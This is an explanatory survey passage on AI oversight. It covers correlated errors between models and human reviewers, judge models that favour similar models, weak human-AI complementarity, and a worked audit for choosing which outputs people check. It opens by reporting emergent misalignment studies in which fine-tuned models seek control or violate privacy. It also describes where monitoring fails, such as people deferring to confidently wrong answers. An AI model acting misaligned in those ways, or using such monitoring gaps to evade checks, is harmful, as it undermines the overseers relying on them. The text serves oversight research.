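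Later work suggests the effect is less uniform and less stable than it first appeared. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the measured rate changes substantially when a different judge or threshold scores the same answers. It also reports that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice tend to give harmful recommendations. A single rate doesn't show that difference, which matters for predicting what such a model will do. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the length of the answers in the training data largely explained why a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once. When the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make the models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly.

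Researchers have begun to find rules that might help predict how far misalignment will spread. In experiments with synthetic data, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that the better a model had learned a task before the harmful fine-tuning, the further misalignment spread from that task. The correlation was strong but rested on only six data points, and nobody has yet shown that it predicts the outcome for a new task on a large commercial model.

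In the *reversal curse*, by contrast, training changes a model less than people expect. Lukas Berglund, Owain Evans and colleagues described the effect in 2023, after fine-tuning models on invented statements of the form "A is B", such as a name followed by a description. When given the description, the models could not supply the name. GPT-4 showed a similar gap on real facts. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. People also recall some things, such as the alphabet, better in the order they learned them, but someone who has just learned who wrote a song can usually say what that person wrote.

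The curse affects facts that a model has to recall from training. If the statement is in the prompt, even 2023 models could usually reverse it. Later researchers reduced the problem by also training models on text in reversed order. The GPT-4 figures are therefore a poor guide to how a current model will do, also because it may have seen the same fact stated both ways or be able to look it up. To check whether the curse persists, researchers would have to fine-tune the model on newly invented facts and ask about them in both directions, with search turned off.

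## Measuring whether a human overseer catches what a model misses

An overseer who cannot predict where a model will fail may still catch its mistakes, as long as the two fail on different items. Suppose a model and a person check the same reports for faults. The model misses 10% of the faults and the person misses 20%. If their misses are unrelated, the person also misses 20% of the faults that the model missed, so 2% of all faults get past both.

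Misses are rarely unrelated, because some faults are hard for anyone to see. The correlation between two checkers' errors, written φ (phi), is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. With miss rates *a* and *b*, the share that both miss is:

missed by both = *ab* + φ√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*))

Here the square root is √(0.09 × 0.16), or 0.12. A correlation of 0.4 therefore adds 4.8 percentage points to the original 2%, for a total of 6.8%.

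| Correlation of errors | Faults missed by both | Model's misses that the person catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 4.4% | 56% |
| 0.4 | 6.8% | 32% |
| 0.6 | 9.2% | 8% |

At a correlation of 0.67, the person catches nothing that the model missed, although the person still finds 80% of all faults.

This calculation assumes that an alarm from either checker is enough to stop a faulty report. It leaves out false alarms, which have to be counted separately because a checker who objected to every report would catch every fault but be useless. In many tasks, the person and the model give answers instead of raising alarms, and when their answers differ, someone has to decide which one to believe.

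### Telling shared mistakes from different ones

Like error consistency (κ), φ records only whether each answer was right, so it leaves out whether two wrong answers match. This matters to an overseer because comparing two models' answers reveals a problem when they give different wrong answers, but not when they give the same one.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore extended κ to multiple-choice questions. Their measure, CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), uses the probability that each model gives to every option:

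- *Observed agreement*: for each question, multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the results, then average over all questions.
- *Expected agreement* is *m*₁*m*₂ + (1 − *m*₁)(1 − *m*₂)*w*. Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and *w* is the average of 1/(number of options − 1), the chance that two wrong answers picked at random coincide.
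- CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

If only the chosen answers are known, each counts as a probability of 1. Suppose two models answer 100 questions with four options each. Both are right on 55, both are wrong on 15, and each alone is right on another 15. κ is 0.29 regardless of which wrong answers they chose. For CAPA, expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3, or 0.52. Observed agreement is 0.70 and CAPA is 0.38 if the models chose the same wrong option on all 15 shared failures, but these fall to 0.55 and 0.06 if they chose different wrong options on all 15.

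Because CAPA uses probabilities, it also depends on how confident the models are. If a model always gives 50% to each of two options, two copies of it have an observed and an expected agreement of 0.5, so their CAPA is 0 even though they are identical. Confident models can therefore score higher than less confident ones without choosing the same wrong answers more often.

### Models that judge and train other models

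Developers often use one model to mark another's answers. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 exam questions, without showing the judges the correct answers. They measured the similarity between models with CAPA, calculated from a multiple-choice version of the same questions. Judges tended to give higher marks to models more similar to themselves (average correlation 0.84). For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

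Accurate models also tend to resemble accurate judges, which explains part of the correlation. After Goel and colleagues accounted for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. The rest could arise because a judge without the correct answer compares each answer with what it would have said, and so accepts the mistakes it shares. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by grading models against a judge model's own answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

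Similarity also matters when a weak model trains a strong one, which developers may need for tasks that the strong model could learn to do better than its supervisors. Goel and colleagues trained strong models on answers from weaker ones that had already learned the task, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The strong models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, passing their supervisors' 79.2%. They gained most on tasks where they had differed most from their supervisors. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after accounting for the initial difference in accuracy.

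Part of the gain probably came from knowledge that only the weak model had. Goel and colleagues looked at questions that the weak model got right but that the strong model got wrong even when trained on the true answers. When trained by the weak model instead, the strong model got 42% of these questions right, though some of those answers may have been lucky guesses.

### Whether models' errors are converging

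If models become more alike as they improve, a second model will become less useful for checking the first. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models by accuracy and measured each one's similarity (CAPA) to similarly accurate models from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Rising confidence could explain some of this, but the trend also appeared with other measures of similarity.

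Kim and colleagues found the same trend by comparing only the answers that models chose. In a set of exam questions answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random picking. In a harder set answered by 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. But some wrong options are more plausible than others, so models could agree more often than random picking would predict just because they choose the most plausible ones.

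Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed this kind of data, allowing for how hard each question was. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a mistake that all the models share makes a question look hard. OpenAI's models seemed uncorrelated when they were the only ones included, but the correlation reappeared as the researchers added models from other companies. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

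We therefore can't tell from these data whether models share flaws or the questions are just hard. For an overseer choosing between two particular checkers, the proportion of faults that both miss is the same either way. The explanation matters more when deciding how to catch those faults, because adding a person won't help with questions that are hard for everyone.

Later studies confirm that models from different companies share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one implies the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

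effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

Adding more such judges could not raise the number of effective votes above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The majority of the nine was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%, while nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. Differences in how much people disagreed about the items explained only 7% of that shortfall. Kohli reports 5.8 effective votes for human raters on the same material. This comparison somewhat favours people, because the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. If the models all shared a defensible minority reading, they were all counted as wrong.

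*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and measured how similarly each pair writes by checking how much space a compression program saves when it stores their texts together. It also measured how often the models agreed on wrong answers, correcting for chance with a baseline that allows for how tempting each question's wrong answers were to the other models. This corrected agreement averaged 0.167 for the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 for those that wrote least alike. Choosing models that write differently may therefore reduce shared errors, but the most different pairs still had some.

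Neither study tests whether the overlap is still growing as models improve, and one result suggests the opposite. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the weaker models' errors on 62 tasks had an average correlation of 0.90, while those of the two best models, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12. With so few tasks, the 95% interval for that figure runs from about −0.13 to 0.36. Even the upper end is far below 0.90, so models' errors do not always become more alike as the models improve.

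### How many of a model's errors people could correct

People are an obvious choice for an overseer whose errors differ from the model's. Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid raters on their 3,957 oversight questions from eight datasets. People were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, which they call the *opportunity*. On another 15.5%, the *risk*, people would replace a right answer with a wrong one.

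People complemented Sonnet better than a second model, Gemini, did. On the held-out test questions, Sonnet's errors had a correlation of 0.41 with people's errors and 0.60 with Gemini's. Picking the correct answer whenever either member of a pair gave it would have produced 79.1% accuracy for Sonnet and people, compared with 74.9% for Sonnet and Gemini. People were slightly less accurate than Gemini overall, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors on seven of the eight datasets.

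A human overseer would probably have less opportunity to correct the model in ordinary oversight work. Shi and colleagues left out tasks that their screening model already did well, such as finding planted weaknesses in code, where it scored 95.8%. A person could correct at most about 4% of the answers there.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers found a smaller opportunity. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, used 1,886 questions on knowledge, long documents, factual claims and deception, and compared people with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini:

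| | Xu and colleagues, May 2026 | Shi and colleagues, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy | 49.9% | 62.5% |
| Model's accuracy | 68.9% | 65.3% |
| People right, model wrong | 8.9% | 12.7% |
| Change from combining them, compared with the better one alone | +0.4 points (best method) | −0.3 points (average of 260 set-ups) |

In both studies, people could have corrected many of the model's errors, but combining people with the model gained almost nothing. The +0.4 in the earlier study is too small to distinguish from chance, since a study of that size would detect a gain that small only about 5% of the time.

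### Why assistance did not help people catch errors

Shi and colleagues tried two ways of helping the raters. In the first, Sonnet suggested up to three answers in random order, each with a short reason but no indication of Sonnet's confidence. In the second, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

Neither method changed overall accuracy much. It went from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with Sonnet's suggestions and 64.5% with Gemini's smaller questions. But this concealed two opposite changes:

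| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy where Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| People's accuracy where Gemini was wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Where the models were right, people's accuracy rose by 7.3 points with Sonnet's help and 11.5 points with Gemini's. So people moved towards the model's answer whether it was right or wrong. Sonnet was wrong on about 35 questions in every 100, and with its help, the number of those that people could correct fell from about 13 to about seven.

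Showing people several answers did not prevent this. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another suggestion was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on questions about deception, and 16% of the time when judging which of two replies a user had preferred. Gemini's method often left people little to do. On questions about cultural knowledge, it filled in the answers to 96% of the sub-questions in advance.

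The comparison is observational, so it does not establish that the help caused the drop. Shi and colleagues collected data for the three conditions in separate studies, and their records do not show that they assigned people at random. In one dataset, raters judged whether a household robot should carry out a plan. Their accuracy on detailed unsafe plans was 89.7% without help, 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's. But only 11 people supplied the unassisted ratings for that dataset, so a few unusually careful raters could account for much of the difference. The two drops are also not independent evidence, because both use the same unassisted group as the baseline.

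Another difference is that the models that gave help could not search the web, while the versions whose accuracy was measured could on two of the datasets. On one of these, a set of factual questions, people's accuracy fell by 26.3 points when they had Sonnet's suggestions, perhaps partly because the suggestions were poor.

Scoring errors could also create a false effect. On the cultural questions, the program that parsed the answers initially discarded 25.8% of the unassisted ratings because of their format, but only 0.08% of the ratings from Gemini's method. This difference produced most of that method's apparent advantage on the dataset until the team corrected the program.

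Xu and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern. They showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers on questions where the model was unsure. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. So seeing the answers did not clearly make people better at catching errors, but it did not make them worse. One possible reason for the difference is that Shi and colleagues also included questions on which the model was confidently wrong, and its reasons may have been more persuasive on those questions.

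### Why routing added almost nothing

*Routing* means sending each question to either the person or the model. It beats using the model alone only if people receive more questions from the opportunity (those only the person gets right) than from the risk (those only the model gets right). Sending people every question would have lost 2.8 points, because the risk was larger than the opportunity.

Most of the routers that Shi and colleagues tested used confidence, for example by keeping the model's answer unless the person was more confident. For each of the 260 set-ups in the table above, they picked the rule that did best on the test questions themselves, which should inflate the result. Pooled over all the test questions, the best rule for unassisted people and Sonnet reached 68.0%, against 67.0% for Sonnet alone and 79.1% for always choosing correctly between the two answers.

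Confidence was a poor guide to errors where a model was consistently wrong. Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times to many questions about unsafe robot plans, which prevented 39 useful human corrections. One fitted rule always chose Gemini's answer, so it missed all 418 corrections that people could have made. In Xu and colleagues' study, GPT-5-mini's confidence on deception tasks separated its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance.

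Shi and colleagues also tried routing questions by subject. The May study had suggested that people were better at spotting everyday fraud and manipulation, and models at spotting technical sabotage. The team gave GPT-5.4-mini instructions based on patterns like these, and it assigned each question to a person or a model. The patterns from one set of tasks did not carry over to the next. Routing scored 1.1 points below the model alone, a difference that could easily be chance, and 15 points below perfect routing.

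### When nobody knows how good the model is

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, July 2026) asks when a person can be sure of benefiting from a model whose accuracy is unknown. A scientist, for instance, can easily get a thousand predictions from a model but has to run an experiment to check each one.

If the scientist knew how good the predictions were, any new information in them would help. Without that knowledge, the gain is guaranteed if the model's predictions follow the truth to at least some known degree and its errors are negatively correlated with the scientist's. The scientist can then adjust her estimate slightly whenever the model's prediction is higher or lower than she would expect from her own. If the errors may be positively correlated, she needs a stricter condition:

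largest possible covariance of the errors < *c* × *e*

Here *c* is the smallest covariance that the model's predictions could have with the truth, and *e* is the share of the variation in her own estimates that is error. Dividing covariance by the spreads of both quantities gives their correlation. If *c* is 0.5 and *e* is 20%, the errors' covariance must stay below 0.10. If *e* is 60%, the limit rises to 0.30. People with poor estimates can therefore rely on such a model more safely than experts can. Byun and Wilder describe this as a move towards automation.

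They then compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. On ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events, human and model errors correlated at 0.963. For forecasts of the results of 43 survey experiments, the correlation was 0.216. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions.

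Correlations this high are weaker evidence of shared mistakes than they look. Suppose two forecasters both say 70% for many events that really do have a 70% chance. Both are off by 0.3 when an event happens and by 0.7 when it doesn't, so their errors correlate perfectly although neither has made a mistake. People's average squared error in the ForecastBench data was also oddly high, at 0.514. Using the same measure, always answering 50% to yes-or-no questions would score 0.25, so either the forecasts were on a different scale or they were less accurate than a constant guess.

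The survey experiments are more informative, because forecasters had to predict the size of an effect. When Byun and Wilder told the model to reason against the expected view, the correlation between its errors and human errors changed from 0.216 to −0.338. The model's squared error rose from 0.0285 to 0.0351, yet combining its forecasts with the human ones reduced the human error by about 6%, compared with 3% before. But this was the only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task that made the correlation negative, and with only 43 experiments, a difference of three percentage points is weak evidence.

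### Which differences an overseer can use

A difference between a person and a model helps oversight only if the person is right where the model is wrong. Low error consistency does not guarantee this, because it also falls when the person is wrong where the model is right. Someone must also be able to tell which answer to trust before anyone knows the correct one.

Shi and colleagues found one visible sign of this kind in cultural questions that asked whether each of four statements was true. When Sonnet and the people disagreed and Sonnet had marked more than one statement as true, the people were right 96 times and Sonnet 23 times. When Sonnet had marked exactly one, it was right 133 times and the people 20 times. An overseer could therefore use the number of statements Sonnet marked as true to decide which answer to trust, without knowing the correct one. However, 93% of the questions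 had exactly one true statement, so this rule mostly relies on how the designers wrote the test. Telling Sonnet that most questions have one true statement might work as well as asking a person.

Knowing whom to trust matters less when false alarms do little harm. On robot tasks that named specific objects and actions, people refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, and Sonnet refused two that people accepted. Stopping the robot whenever either objected would have caught all 50. It would have blocked 15 more safe tasks than using Sonnet alone and one more than using people alone. Sonnet added little to the human check on these tasks, since it caught only two unsafe ones that people missed.

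An overseer's judgement also has to stay independent of the model's long enough to be useful. Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their own answer before showing them the model's. They also cite earlier work in which people relied on a model more appropriately when they saw the evidence it had found but not its verdict. They recommend testing both ideas on confident wrong answers, because a system that uses confidence to decide which answers people review might never send them to a person.

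## Choosing the measurements for an oversight job

An overseer could measure any of these differences between people and models, but each measurement costs money and many would not change what the overseer does. A divergence score is worth having if it predicts the model's failures on new items better than the model's accuracy and confidence do.

κ can't do this, because it describes a whole set of items and has no value for a single new one. The overseer needs a score for each item, available before anyone knows the right answer. It might be how often the model changes its answer when someone rewords the question, or how hard people expect the item to be.

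### Testing whether a score adds anything

1. Collect items with known answers, record the model's answers and confidence, and split the items into a development set and a test set.
2. On the development set, fit a formula that predicts failure from the model's confidence and its accuracy on each type of item. Fit a second formula that also uses the divergence score.
3. Compare how well the two formulas predict failures on the test set.
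4. Bootstrap the test items, using the same resamples for both formulas, to get a confidence interval for the difference.

If the model will face new subjects, the test set should contain subjects absent from the development set. Formulas are usually scored by *AUROC*, the chance that a formula gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk than a randomly chosen success. Guessing scores 0.5, and Sonnet's stated confidence on Shi and colleagues' questions scored about 0.73.

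Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, ran a test of this kind on two small language models and 8,398 multiple-choice questions. Their score used no human data and measured disagreement between a model and a copy of it stored at lower precision. Adding it to the model's confidence raised the AUROC by 0.009 for the smaller model (95% interval 0.002 to 0.015) and by 0.003 for the larger one (−0.001 to 0.006). Asking the smaller model again with the options in a different order worked much better. Its AUROC was 0.049 higher than that of one standard confidence measure, and it took about a third more computation than running the copy. A new score should therefore be compared with other methods that need little computation, as well as with confidence.

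A predictor can also get a high AUROC by telling hard items from easy ones. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) examined formulas that predict whether an AI agent's attempt to fix a software problem will fail. The difficulty of the problem alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.92. Among attempts at the same problem, the formulas scored 0.60 to 0.61, while the identity of the model that made the attempt scored 0.72. Adding a formula's score to the model's identity did not improve the prediction.

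*When AI Advisors Agree* (2026) describes a similar problem in price forecasts by a panel of AI models. The average error was 10.3 percentage points where the models disagreed least and 21.1 where they disagreed most. But simply forecasting that prices would not change gave almost the same errors, 9.9 and 21.2. Disagreement predicted large price moves, which is useful for judging risk, but it did not show when the panel was better than the simple forecast.

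*Beyond Confidence* (2026) found a larger gain by having models also rate other aspects of a task, such as the effort it required. Using the best of these ratings improved the AUROC by 8 to 10 points on average over confidence alone. An overseer can collect such ratings without recruiting anyone, so a score that requires human participants should beat them too.

### What human-likeness predicts

One might hope that a vision model that resembles people would also resist adversarial attacks, since people mostly do. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on 118 vision models. They took each model's scores on 106 Brain-Score benchmarks and attacked it with changes of up to one brightness step per pixel. The table shows how much of the variation in accuracy under attack each group of benchmarks explained at best:

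| Average score on | Variation explained | Attack strengths with a significant link |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to brain recordings | 13% | All three |
| Similarity to human behaviour | 7.1% | Weakest only |
| Practical tasks, such as recognising distorted images | 27% | Two weakest |

Average performance on practical tasks predicted resistance to attacks better than average resemblance to brains or behaviour did. Some individual benchmarks did better than these averages, especially those about texture and shape, including shape bias on cue-conflict images. Many of the behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with resistance to the stronger attacks. Hoak and colleagues calculated 318 correlations, so some of the strongest may be due to chance, and related models are not independent evidence. To find out whether a model resists attacks, it is better to attack it, as they did, than to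 rely on these correlations.

Resistance to adversarial attack does not guarantee human-like categories. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two attack-resistant classifiers disagreed. For example, one might label a picture a lion and the other a race car. Sixty people chose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices on its own pictures 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of other people matched those choices at least 85% of the time.

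The average of about 50% was unavoidable because the two classifiers always chose opposite labels, so any answer could match only one of them. But a classifier with human-like categories could have scored far above the others, and none did. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 attack-resistant models that had not been used to make the pictures. These models agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. This is better evidence of a gap, but only for pictures designed to make such models disagree.

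Training models towards human judgements has had more encouraging results. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) adjusted a large vision model to predict which of three photographs people would pick as the odd one out. They then had it judge ten million new sets of three and trained other models to reproduce its judgements. On new questions about broadly different categories, these other models matched the usual human choice 66–69% of the time, up from 36–57%. Their uncertainty also better predicted which questions people answered slowly.

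The trained models also did better on practical tests. When they learned categories from one labelled example each, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. On natural photographs that models tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. Some of this improvement could come from learning from a large, capable model rather than from the human data. Separating these effects requires comparing the trained models with others trained in the same way on the large model's judgements from before it was adjusted. The gains on photographs do not contradict the weak links that Hoak and colleagues found, because the photographs were not deliberate attacks.

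### Forecasting failure from what a task demands

Another approach is to describe the task in terms that people understand, without measuring how human-like the model is. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) introduces 18 scales for rating a question's demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science or understanding other minds. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people.

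The researchers then estimated 15 models' abilities on the same scales. A model with an ability of 4 has about a 50% chance of correctly answering questions that demand level 4. One model had abilities of 4.5 in quantitative and 4.3 in logical reasoning. It got 90.5% right on a set of school mathematics problems with typical demands of 2 and 1 on those scales, but only 13.3% on olympiad problems with demands around 4 and 5.

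The 2025 preprint of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* forecasts success on individual questions with a formula for each model, trained on the demand ratings and a rating of how hard the answer was to guess. The formulas' average AUROC was 0.84 on familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model trained to make the same forecasts from the question's text scored 0.84 on familiar tasks and 0.79 on new ones, and fell further on new benchmarks. Using a model's average accuracy as the forecast scores 0.5, because it gives every question the same chance of success. The loss on new benchmarks was largest for reasoning models, at 0.05 to 0.11.

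These results are strong for ratings that nobody tailored to a particular model. But some of the 0.84 may come from distinguishing hard tasks from easy ones, which helps less when all the work is of one kind. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models' own uncertainty predicts no better than outside forecasts, but an overseer who already has the model's confidence would need to test whether adding the scales improves predictions.

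Simpler human ratings may also help. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.35 and 0.54 between human difficulty ratings and the error rates of a group of models on two sets of mathematics problems. Sehwag and colleagues found that models were less accurate on scientific predictions that experts rated as harder, although the models' own difficulty ratings were useless as a guide to their accuracy.

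### Would human-like failures be easier to oversee?

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) argues that AI models learn from what people write and do, but that much of the thinking behind it leaves little trace. For example, people notice that a plan is failing and switch to another without writing this down. The paper argues that models therefore learn such processes poorly, do well on some tasks and badly on similar ones, and fail in ways that people do not expect.

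In one test, Mineault and colleagues asked leading models from late 2025 to write a web page with three chess puzzles. The models usually produced a working board but often included impossible positions, which a novice programmer would probably have checked for. The researchers propose training models on records of human thinking, such as eye movements, spoken reasoning and brain activity. They expect the resulting systems to fail in ways that people can "understand, anticipate, and correct".

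They also compare how success falls as tasks get longer. If someone succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks and their risk of failure per hour is constant, their success rate falls to 50% at about three hours. With the decline seen in models since GPT-4, it would reach 50% at about five hours, and with the decline seen in people, at about 25, perhaps because people notice and fix their mistakes. But the human curve is based on only two points, 50% success at 90 minutes and about 20% at 16 hours. It also measures only how often people fail, not whether anyone can understand their failures. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether their training would work, and suggest collecting about 500 hours of data as a first test.

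The main objection is that a human-like model may share people's blind spots. Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that a perfect match to human judgement may be undesirable because human judgement is flawed. To catch an error, an overseer has to both look at it and recognise it. Suppose a model makes 100 errors and a reviewer can check a fifth of its work. If the errors are unpredictable, the reviewer sees 20 and catches 16 if they recognise 80% of those. If the errors are human-like, the reviewer may know where to look and see 50, but would catch 20 if they recognised 40% of those, and only 15 if they recognised 30%.

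Human-likeness could therefore help or hurt, and an overseer should measure the two steps separately. A model could show doubt in ways that people understand but make mistakes on different items than people do, which would be better for oversight than resembling people in both respects.

### A worked audit

Suppose a company's model labels factual claims as true or false. Reviewers have time to check one claim in five, and their label replaces the model's. All the numbers for this company are illustrative.

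The company wants to know whether reviewers should choose claims differently. They now use a formula that combines the model's stated confidence with how often it gives the same verdict when asked ten times. Stated confidence alone would be a weak baseline. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) found that a small model's stated confidence averaged about 99% on trivia questions and had an AUROC of only 0.53. A measure that compared five repeated answers scored 0.19 higher than one that combined stated confidence with signs of hesitation in the model's reasoning.

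The audit uses 3,000 recent claims from the company's work, the earliest 1,000 for development and the latest 2,000 for testing. Claims that appeared after the model's training are less likely to be contaminated. Specialists determine whether each claim is true without seeing any verdicts. The human group is the reviewers who do the job. They have their usual time and search tools, and they decide before they see the model's answer.

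A second reviewer also reviews 300 of the claims to measure how often people agree. The model's confidence can't replace this measurement. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) found correlations of only 0.24 to 0.55 between a model's uncertainty about images and disagreement among the people who labelled them.

*The measures.* The audit uses three:

- The reviewers' accuracy on claims the model gets wrong, and on claims it gets right.
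- How often the model's verdict changes over five rewordings. Reviewers first confirm on a sample that the rewordings do not change their own verdicts.
- A reviewer's quick guess at how hard each claim will be to check.

The rewordings replace five of the ten repeated answers, so the new rule requires no extra runs of the model.

The company counts net corrections, the number of model errors that reviewers correct minus the number of right verdicts they overturn. It decides in advance to switch to a new rule if it gives at least 10 more net corrections on the test claims and the 95% interval for the gain is above zero. If reviewers are right on less than a third of the model's errors, the company will pay for better sources or specialist reviewers instead, because choosing claims better would achieve little.

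*The findings.* The model is wrong on 240 of the 2,000 test claims, and reviewers are right on 146 of those. They are wrong on 90 of the 1,760 claims that the model gets right. Each rule picks 400 claims:

| Rule for choosing claims | Model errors among the 400 | Errors corrected | Right verdicts overturned | Net corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 48 | 29 | 18 | 11 |
| Current rule | 108 | 66 | 20 | 46 |
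| With rewordings | 132 | 84 | 20 | 64 |
| With difficulty guesses | 110 | 66 | 21 | 45 |

The rewordings give 18 more net corrections than the current rule. Suppose the outcomes differ on 60 claims, with the rewordings better on 39 and worse on 21. The standard error is then about √60, or 7.7, and the 95% interval is about 3 to 33. With half as many claims, a proportionate gain of 9 would have an interval of roughly −2 to 20, which includes zero, so the audit would have been inconclusive.

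κ between the model and the reviewers is 0.38. It is the same whichever rule the company uses, so it could not have settled the question.

*The report.* The company's report might read:

> We recommend that reviewers start using rewordings to choose which claims to check. On 2,000 recent claims, this gave 18 more net corrections than the current rule for the same review time (95% interval 3 to 33). The true gain may be smaller than the minimum of 10 we had set. Difficulty guesses did not help. Under the new rule, 156 of the model's 240 errors would still get through, including 94 that reviewers also got wrong and that no way of choosing claims would catch. The results apply to this version of the model and to the subjects we tested. We will repeat the audit when either changes.

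### Matching measures to questions

The audit was about which outputs to check. Other jobs require other measures:

| Oversight question | Suitable measure | Main way it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Which outputs should people check? | Added prediction of failures on held-out items | The score may only separate hard items from easy ones |
| Would people catch the model's errors? | People's accuracy on the items it gets wrong | People do worse once they have seen the model's answer |
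| Would a second model catch them? | How often both give the same wrong answer | Very hard questions can look like shared flaws |
| Do users know what to delegate? | Their forecasts of the model's success | Always predicting success scores well if failures are rare |
| Which image features does the model need? | Accuracy after suppressing each feature | Different ways of suppressing a feature give different results |
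| Which vision model fails most like people? | κ at matched levels of difficulty | The ranking changes with how hard the images are |
| Can someone fool the model on purpose? | Direct attacks on the model | Resisting known attacks does not rule out new ones |
| Can the model stand in for survey respondents? | Match to the spread of human answers | A good match on averages hides missing variety |
| Does its explanation describe how it got the answer? | Tracing and altering its internal features | Tracing captures only part of the computation |

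### When to ignore a striking difference

An overseer can ignore any difference that would not change what anyone does. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers by a two-path method unlike the one schools teach. This would matter to someone who relied on the model's account of its method to decide whether the answer was right, but not to someone who checked every sum with a calculator.

The choice of measurements also depends on where the inputs come from. Model metamers that look like noise are unlikely to reach a factory camera that photographs the same parts all day. They matter more for a website that accepts pictures from strangers, because someone may make them deliberately.

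If a difference between a model's cognition and a human's causes no failures in *n* independent tests on typical inputs, the true failure rate on such inputs could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. After 300 tests without a failure, the rate could still be about 1%. That may be acceptable for a model that sorts holiday photographs, but not for one that can delete a hospital's records.
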